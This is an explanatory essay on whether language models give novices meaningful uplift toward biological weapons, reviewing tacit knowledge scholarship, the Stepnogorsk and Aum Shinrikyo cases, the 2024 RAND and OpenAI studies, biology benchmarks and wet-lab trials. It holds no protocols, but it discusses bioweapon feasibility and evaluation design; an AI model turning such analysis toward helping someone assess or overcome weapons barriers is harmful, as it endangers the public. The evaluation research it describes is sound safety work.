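# The tacit knowledge argument in debates over AI and biological weapons

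## What is tacit knowledge, and why is it thought to limit biological weapons programs?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but cannot fully put into words, or have not put into words. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down or pass on in words, formulas or diagrams. Historians and sociologists of weapons programs argue that biological weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and that this helps explain why well-funded programs with good access to the scientific literature struggled to make them. The argument is now also used in debates over artificial intelligence. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks through text, so they may not make much difference if weapons programs were never held back by a lack of written information.

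The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. According to Kathleen Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that science always requires conceptual and sensory knowledge as well as explicit information. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 explained markets by the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but often cannot put into words.

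A bread recipe is explicit knowledge. It may tell the cook to knead until the dough feels right, but recognizing that feel is tacit knowledge. A cook gains it by baking many loaves and can't get it from rereading the recipe.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers two very different obstacles, and the ambiguity causes much of the later confusion in the debate. A patient writer could write down knowledge that has not yet been formulated, but not knowledge that cannot be.

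Biosecurity writers therefore divide the concept into types. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, uses three. Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that somebody could write down but usually doesn't, or that is hard to find, such as the fact that a particular oven runs hot and the loaf should come out early. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of hand and eye learned by practice, such as kneading dough. Reading a description of the skill is not enough to acquire it. Communal tacit knowledge is held by a team or organization as a whole rather than by any single member. For example, a restaurant kitchen can get eighty dinners out on time even though no one in it could explain the whole operation.

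Researchers disagree about whether communal tacit knowledge can be written down. Vogel finds two views in the research. The first is that a team's knowledge is just the sum of what its members know, so in principle they could take it apart and reassemble it elsewhere. The second is that long collaboration produces new knowledge that cannot be divided among individual members. Jia and colleagues lean toward the first view and allow that communal knowledge may turn out to be weak or somatic knowledge that happens to be held by a group.

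How much a model that produces text could help depends on these distinctions. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### From lasers to weapons laboratories

The evidence began with a 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins of British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. Although the design had been published, Collins found no laboratory that had got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins later described two ways people acquire tacit knowledge, which Vogel summarizes as "learning by doing", or slow trial and error, and "learning by example",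 as an apprentice learns from a master.

Another of Collins's cases is more instructive, I think it fair to say, because it shows two kinds of tacit knowledge at once.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, gives an example from physics in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire crystals so good that Western groups suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory how to hang the crystal from a greased thread, using human skin oil because it worked better than animal grease. This was weak tacit knowledge, since it could be written down in one line. The British team still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet figures, and having the technique in writing would not have spared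 them that year.

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons design in a long 1995 paper. In a summary for The Independent, they recalled that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The paper's title refers to the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, which could happen if the necessary skill is held by people and dies out with them.

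Vogel made the corresponding case for biology, arguing against de-skilling, the claim that a new technology lets people with less training do what once took experts. She cites the sociologist Michael Lynch, who found that even highly skilled practitioners could not competently carry out some published techniques without training in the laboratory that had introduced them. She also contrasts a "biotech revolution" model, in which powerful tools spread quickly to everyone, with a "biotech evolution" model. The evolution model is based on case studies of 20 to 30 years, in which innovations typically took 35 years to become useful. Those studies covered commercial biotechnology, though, and a company's standard for a useful product is a poor guide to what a terrorist would accept.

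In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson complain that discussions of weapons programs often marginalize tacit knowledge, which they call a "somewhat slippery concept". They also argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Scholars who take the barrier seriously were therefore suggesting that computers might weaken it before the current language models existed.

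Policymakers mostly ignored tacit knowledge. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) reviewed influential policy reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology and did not find the term in any of the main ones. They argue that the idea embarrasses institutions on both sides because it undermines the promise that biology is becoming easy to engineer, and therefore also the alarm about misuse.

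### Stepnogorsk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is the fullest statement of the historical case. The book draws on over a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan and interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programs, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews with a reply from the author. It compares the programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

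The best-known episode concerns a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that was supposed to produce a weapon designed by a Russian institute. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but its staff still could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to Kazakhstan and worked alongside them. They then needed three more years of experiments and tests to adapt the process to the plant's infrastructure, the expertise on site and local conditions. The whole effort took five years, and the product differed from the original design.

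A separate account, NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, describes a larger movement of people, with core specialists and equipment transferring from a Russian military institute to the plant over several years. The two accounts give different dates, but in both, the knowledge arrived with the people who had it.

According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a protocol records what worked in one building, with that building's equipment, supplies and staff, and omits much of what mattered there because nobody had reason to notice it. Using the protocol elsewhere therefore requires new research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a team knows more than the sum of what its members know, and that this communal knowledge tends to disappear when the team separates. No individual can hold every form of tacit knowledge that a weapon requires, since each stage of the work calls on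 different people. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel reaches a similar conclusion from her study of a Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, writing that a militarily useful weapon requires more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

The Stepnogorsk case is good evidence that documents and samples were not enough, but weaker evidence of how much know-how was missing. Starting up an industrial process at a new site takes time in any industry, and on these figures local adaptation took three of the five years. Adaptation involves both tacit knowledge and ordinary experimental work, and the published account does not separate the two. Stepnogorsk was also trying to meet the Soviet military's requirements, which differ from those of a small group that wants to do harm.

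Other programs also moved slowly. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute whose accomplished virologists spent their first five years learning weapons work from experienced weapons scientists. Veterans of the American program told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

Aum Shinrikyo is the case closest to present-day worries. The cult had an estimated $1 billion, according to Olvera in *Tacit Knowledge*, but its attempt at a biological attack harmed no one. Accounts of its expertise differ. Olvera says the group had doctors, engineers and microbiologists who had no experience of the specific steps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that the people on the project had practically no relevant expertise. If she is right, the failure shows that untrained people fail, but it is little evidence of what a competent biologist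 would have lacked.

### The argument applied to AI

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Making a biological weapon requires know-how that text does not carry.
2. Language models supply text.
3. So language models add little for people who lack the know-how.

Olvera states the argument more carefully, as a conditional. AI makes a big difference if the hard part is finding information, but it contributes less, at least for now, if the hard part is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel and years of practice.

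The conclusion follows from the two premises only if we also assume that text cannot help people acquire the know-how, and the bread example makes that doubtful. Learners have to knead the dough themselves, but a good book, or a patient adviser who answers questions about each failed loaf, may well help them learn faster. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad, which experiments can test.

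The first premise is also too coarse. It holds for somatic skill and perhaps for communal knowledge, but not for weak tacit knowledge, which by definition somebody could write down. Jia and colleagues object to the single label "tacit knowledge" because it groups basic bench skills, which students pick up routinely, with the judgment to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. This makes all the skills look as hard to acquire as the hardest one. They accept that the need for expert judgment is a real obstacle for novices, meaning people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. But they ask which skills a dangerous outcome depends on, and the historical studies were not designed to answer that question.

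### How much the history can bear

The book covers only five programs, four of which belonged to states. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes that it includes only one terrorist group, Aum, which, with its money and stable surroundings, operated more like a state than most such groups do. The book also explains outcomes by many factors. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, counts three inside a program (organization, management style and social context) and five outside it, including foreign assistance, political priority and economic circumstances. With eight factors and five cases, nobody can isolate the contribution of missing know-how. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked for a table comparing the cases factor by factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that a table might oversimplify the factors' complex interactions, which may be true but leaves readers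 with no way to check.

Bad management alone could explain much of these programs' failure. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists. The director of the South African program used its resources for personal gain. The Soviet program suffered from political interference and fragmentation. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans asks how the Soviet program accomplished anything if it was as badly run as the book maintains. The host of Hear This Idea infers that if these programs failed because the people running them were inept, the next group might have a better manager.

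Hymans also complains that the book never clearly defines success. Armies want precision, predictable effects and safety for their own troops. Someone who wants only to kill does not need those things, so a program can fail by military standards and still be extremely dangerous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a footnote defines an effective weapon as one that can produce mass casualties when delivered, as opposed to localized contamination. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three programs failed. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves out smaller attacks. Hymans notes that South Africa's program supplied weapons for assassinations, which is what its overseers had asked for.

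The answer to the management objection is that covert groups face the same handicaps, usually in a worse form. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), the article that preceded the book, finds the same constraints in small programs as in large ones and argues that secrecy tightens them. A group in hiding has to divide up its work, so the person with a problem may never meet the person who could solve it. It has to put loyalty ahead of competence when choosing members. It also has to move when it fears discovery, and Egert's review reports that Aum lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

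That is a good reason to expect most covert groups to fail. It gives less support to the argument about AI, because it attributes much of the trouble to secrecy and organization, while the argument's first premise is about know-how that text does not convey. These two kinds of obstacle are easiest to distinguish in the case of a person working alone, who would not have to keep secrets from colleagues or promote people for loyalty, but would also have no team to supply missing skills. None of the five cases involves such a person. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not treat the record as a guarantee that future attempts will fail. When Montgomery suggested in the roundtable that hostile governments and groups be left to waste their money on weapons that would not work, she objected that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

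## What did the RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 test?

In January 2024, RAND, an American policy research institute, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published experiments within a week of each other. Both compared people who had the internet with people who had the internet and a language model. The historical cases could not show what a language model would change, because none of those programs had one. Earlier work with chatbots lacked this comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The organizers concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group worked from the internet alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added.

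Both 2024 experiments used models from 2023 that are now long out of date, so their results are only of historical interest. The design still matters because developers have kept using it.

### RAND's twelve teams

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 three-person teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack. They wrote four fictional scenarios and gave each one to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B", whose names the researchers withheld. They suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to produce a written plan.

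Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores (the square root of their product), which penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
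|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 of the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan scored close to 7, the start of the "satisfactory" range.

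This result is decent evidence that the 2023 models did not turn poor plans into workable ones, which would have taken three or four points, but it is weak evidence against more modest help. The scores varied so much from team to team that Mouton and colleagues estimated the experiment could at best have detected a difference of about one point. They would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the scores in the table runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better.

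The comparison group had only four teams, so one unusual team can shift the result substantially. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four. Leaving out that scenario widens the models' apparent disadvantage from 0.22 to 0.57. The researchers cautioned that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

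Users' impressions could not replace the scores, because the lowest-scoring of the twelve teams had said it was getting the information it needed from its model.

RAND ran three extra teams, all with a model and all on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

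That conclusion is plausible, but three hand-picked teams are weak evidence for it. The third team started and finished later than the others. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. There was also no internet-only team of either kind, so nobody knows how these people would have done without a model. When the researchers reviewed the third team's work, they attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature.

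### OpenAI's hundred participants

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues tested 100 people working alone. Fifty had biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of making a biological threat. The questions covered different agents and processes so that no participant would learn a complete method. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers.

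On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It did not save time or make the questions feel easier. The experts' larger gain may have come from their model rather than their expertise, because they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version.

None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five measures, five questions and two groups, there were as many as 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 50 comparisons would produce two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001.

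According to a footnote, if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The accompanying passage gives gains for both experts and students, but "this difference" almost certainly refers to the experts' gain, which is more than three times as large.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction a mistake. He argued that it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and that this study had an obvious one, that a language model makes people more accurate. He also noted that the experts did better with GPT-4 on all five questions, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if each question were a coin flip. That figure overstates the case, because the same 50 experts answered every question, and a few strong people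 in the GPT-4 group could have raised its scores on all five. His main objection is stronger, because total accuracy is the natural summary of what the study set out to measure, although choosing it after seeing the data would risk the problem that corrections are meant to prevent. Marcus recommended a larger group of experts and a single test specified in advance.

OpenAI's researchers partly agreed with this line of criticism. They described the study as a possible "tripwire" for dangerous capabilities, and argued that missing a real danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm, which is the error standard statistics are designed to avoid. Their strict correction made misses more likely, so it suited that purpose poorly. They also counted answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 and found more of them with GPT-4 on almost every question, though again without statistical significance.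 But they admitted that nobody knew which score should cause concern, and a more lenient statistical test would not have settled that.

### Written answers

Neither study put anyone in a laboratory. Mouton and colleagues scored only the planning phase. They cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's point that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. OpenAI noted that its questions tested access to information, not the physical work. Los Alamos National Laboratory, announcing a later collaboration with OpenAI, described the earlier experiments as having "focused on human performance in written tasks".

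These studies could not have confirmed or refuted the tacit knowledge argument, because they tested what people could write, and the argument is about the skill needed to carry out a written plan. If the teams with models had written far better plans, a defender of the argument could have replied that a good plan does not give anyone that skill. The actual results do not support the argument either, because they fit two different explanations. A lack of written information may never have been the obstacle, or it may have been the obstacle and the models of 2023 supplied little that a search engine did not. Only observing people at work in the laboratory could show which explanation is right, and a large trial of that kind came later.

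No one on RAND's highest-scoring team had a background in biology, though members of some other teams did. The team succeeded largely by reading well. If careful readers can outscore people with biology experience, the test mostly measures explicit knowledge. On two of the five questions in OpenAI's study, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts who had years of laboratory experience but only the internet to consult.

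One of OpenAI's measures, "completeness", recorded whether an answer included "all tacit information needed to complete key steps". Participants had to write this information down, so it could only be weak tacit knowledge. GPT-4 raised the score by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, but again neither increase was statistically significant.

The measure is doubtful even for weak tacit knowledge. The researchers noted that language models produce long, detailed answers, while people searching the web don't always record every useful thing they find. GPT-4 may therefore have changed how much people wrote down more than how much they knew. Written answers also cannot show somatic skill, and the study could not test communal knowledge because everyone worked alone for a few hours.

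### The rarity of biological terrorism

Neither group of researchers tested how hard a biological attack is to carry out in practice, but both used that difficulty to explain why biological terrorism is rare. Mouton and colleagues suggested that carrying out such an attack is fundamentally hard, and cited a database listing 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The median number of deaths was zero. (They give the share as 0.0001 percent, but 36 out of 209,706 is about 0.017 percent.) OpenAI's researchers noted that their participants could find detailed methods and troubleshooting advice with a quick online search, yet attacks remained rare. They concluded that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or relevant expertise, and added that wider access to cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could change this.

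The rarity of biological attacks is some evidence that attackers lack more than information, since otherwise the internet should already have led to more of them. But they may also be rare for other reasons, the simplest being that few terrorists want to use biology when guns and bombs are familiar and reliable. Most of the attackers in the 209,670 other cases presumably never considered a biological weapon, so those cases provide very little evidence of how hard a biological attack would have been.

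*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Only 23 led to actual use, four caused ten or more casualties, and none caused 100. About three quarters of the plots therefore never reached use, which suggests that the task is difficult or that the police are effective, but the figures do not separate missing know-how from arrests, poor planning or lost nerve. The sample is also small, and zero attacks with 100 or more casualties in 23 uses is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one in eight. Most of the plots also predate capable language models, so the record cannot establish what happens once plotters have them.

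### From "no effect" to "not conclusive"

Public accounts of the two studies were often more confident than the studies themselves. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) described existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate" an attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* was jokier, and another newsletter ran the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*. Anders's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (2024) stayed closer to the company's wording, though OpenAI's study tested written answers rather than the ability to create a bioweapon.

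*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), published that April by the American technology think tank ITIF, cited both studies to warn against regulating AI too early. It also cited a reassuring paper by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024), which the US Congress created. The staff stated that the paper did not necessarily represent the commission's official position.

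In March, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither study should be treated as conclusive. RAND had tested how well people wrote plans and OpenAI how well they found information, so he thought statements about the risk of an attack, or about creating a threat, went too far. He noted that the same differences might have been statistically significant with larger samples. He also objected that numerical scores hide detail, since two of RAND's plans could fail for entirely different reasons and get the same score. OpenAI gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps that depended on it, even if those steps were correct. OpenAI had a reason for this rule, since a failed first step would stop the real work too, but the rule could hide partial help from a model. Walsh was less accurate in saying that OpenAI had used only one scenario,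 because its five questions covered different agents.

The two null results are also less independent than they look. Peppin and colleagues noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the early studies. According to Mouton and colleagues, it supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of the eight judges. For OpenAI, it wrote the questions and the scoring rubrics. This is no evidence of bias, but if its specialists overlooked something when judging how dangerous an answer was, that could have affected both studies. Peppin and colleagues still concluded in December 2024 that the language models then available posed no immediate risk, and stressed that an attack requires much more than information. A year later RAND published the opposite view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) faulted safety assessments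 for relying on the tacit knowledge argument.

Later research has answered one of Walsh's complaints by using larger samples. Gupta and colleagues, working mostly at Amazon, collected plans for four kinds of weapon from 527 people, 139 of them in the biology part of the study, and found no material uplift in biology from a newer model. But experts again judged written plans that nobody carried out. Small studies of this kind also continue. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), evaluators compared plans that 20 people had written with help from either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, and the evaluators concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Finding no clear difference between the two models cannot support that conclusion, because both might help equally.

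## Do language models help beginners do real laboratory work?

Researchers test what language models know about laboratory work mostly by giving them exams. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio wrote and calls its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark" (a benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models). According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the questions are about troubleshooting complex virology procedures. They often include an image and often depend explicitly on tacit knowledge, and SecureBio tried to use only questions whose answers are not online.

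Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out exactly the true ones, so random guessing would get even a four-statement question right only one time in 16. Experts score about 22 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61 percent on the questions it answered, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

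OpenAI (2025) described two similar tests in the safety documentation for its gpt-oss models. One, called "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is a multiple-choice test that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, the contractor involved in both 2024 studies. OpenAI deliberately made the tacit knowledge questions hard for outsiders, who would need to track down a paper's authors or know the right people to answer them. In the other test, TroubleshootingBench, models have to find and fix errors in expert-written protocols that rely on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still lists TroubleshootingBench among the company's tests.

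All of these questions have written answers, so they test weak tacit knowledge at most. High scores are good evidence against a broad version of the tacit knowledge argument, in which text carries none of the know-how that experts pick up at work. But they provide no evidence about manual skill, which the British physicists in the sapphire experiments still needed after they knew about the greased thread.

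Questions with images come a little closer to testing somatic skill, which includes judging by eye whether cells look healthy. But somebody has already noticed the problem, taken the photograph and described the experiment in the right terms, which a beginner at the bench has to do before asking a model for help.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many biology benchmark tasks have become too easy to be informative, though the hardest ones remain useful. Newer tests more closely resemble daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* uses 100 tasks built around raw, often ambiguous results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models met about 41 percent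 of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their answers after a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

This weakness matters because deciding what to try next is close to the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues accept as a real obstacle for novices. However, the score is a rough measure of it because the criteria are based on what one laboratory decided, and an equally sensible alternative could lose points.

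### Novices with a model at a desk

These exams test models on their own. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) instead tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had several models from 2025. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

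That number is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right answers to wrong ones in each group, and it makes the gain sound larger than it was. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is still a big effect, at roughly three and a half times the accuracy without models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, and experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices "ample time".

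Ten people from outside the sciences took all six written tests, so the estimate depends heavily on how those ten used the models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing problems. Models helped on every set except a virology design problem, for which everyone received the key research paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would have helped mainly by finding that paper, so handing it out left them little to contribute.

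The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a written test, a novice can submit a model's answer without understanding it, and in this study novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The result therefore largely measures the models' ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the historical barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, but their evidence does not show this, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the results carry over to a physical laboratory.

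### The first laboratory trials

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models help beginners carry out a laboratory procedure. Their participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Three of the five with a model completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the models' favor about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, and they presented the study as a pilot. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

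The main experiment is much larger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research nonprofit. Kathleen Vogel, who argued against the claim that biology is being de-skilled, sat on the advisory board, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

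The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to find their own protocols, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from an inventory that included things they did not need. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours on how to use language models. They could not email anyone or post on a forum. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model. Four fifths of the participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many had more background in the subject than experience in the laboratory.

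The five tasks used low-risk materials and together resembled the work of building a virus. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), a task that began with a design choice and continued with bench work, and virus production. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be completing all three.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
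|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Design choice and bench work | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Laboratory measurement (extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77) | 7% (5 of 76) |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure. The risk ratio, meaning the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

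The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, since it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting one. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, so the trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect.

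### What the forecasters expected

Most specialists had expected the models to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

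Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be noise. But their forecast for the group without AI suggests that skilled people underestimated how hard the tasks are for beginners, as one would expect if much of the skill is tacit.

The forecasters did not treat the result as decisive. Parry and colleagues also asked them for the probability that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 did not change their answer. If a future trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without, the median estimate would be 0.7 percent.

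### Signs of modest help

Models appeared to help more on individual tasks than on the main measure. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement; the more usual two-sided test would give a P-value of roughly 0.1. The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent (P = 0.025), but leaving out dropouts weakens the random assignment that makes a trial trustworthy. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

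When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that using a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 14 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5 percent. Pooling makes better use of scarce data, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it depends on assumptions about how alike the tasks are. At most, the result supports the conclusion that language models probably help novices somewhat, but probably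 not a lot.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Because each model was rated separately, this ranking may understate how helpful the models were as a group. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text. That supports the idea that text conveys hand skills poorly, but not the idea that such skills require a teacher in the room, since the videos are free and the group without AI had them too.

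Specialists regard cell culture as a skill that students learn from a mentor, because it depends on clean handling and a trained eye. Yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it with no mentor. Hong and colleagues write that success was "much higher at baseline than anticipated" and that this challenges the assumption that the task would be hard because of its tacit component. The result fits SecureBio's argument that basic bench skills are easy to acquire. The beginners did worst on tasks with more steps and decisions, where a low score could reflect poor manual skill, poor planning or a lack of time.

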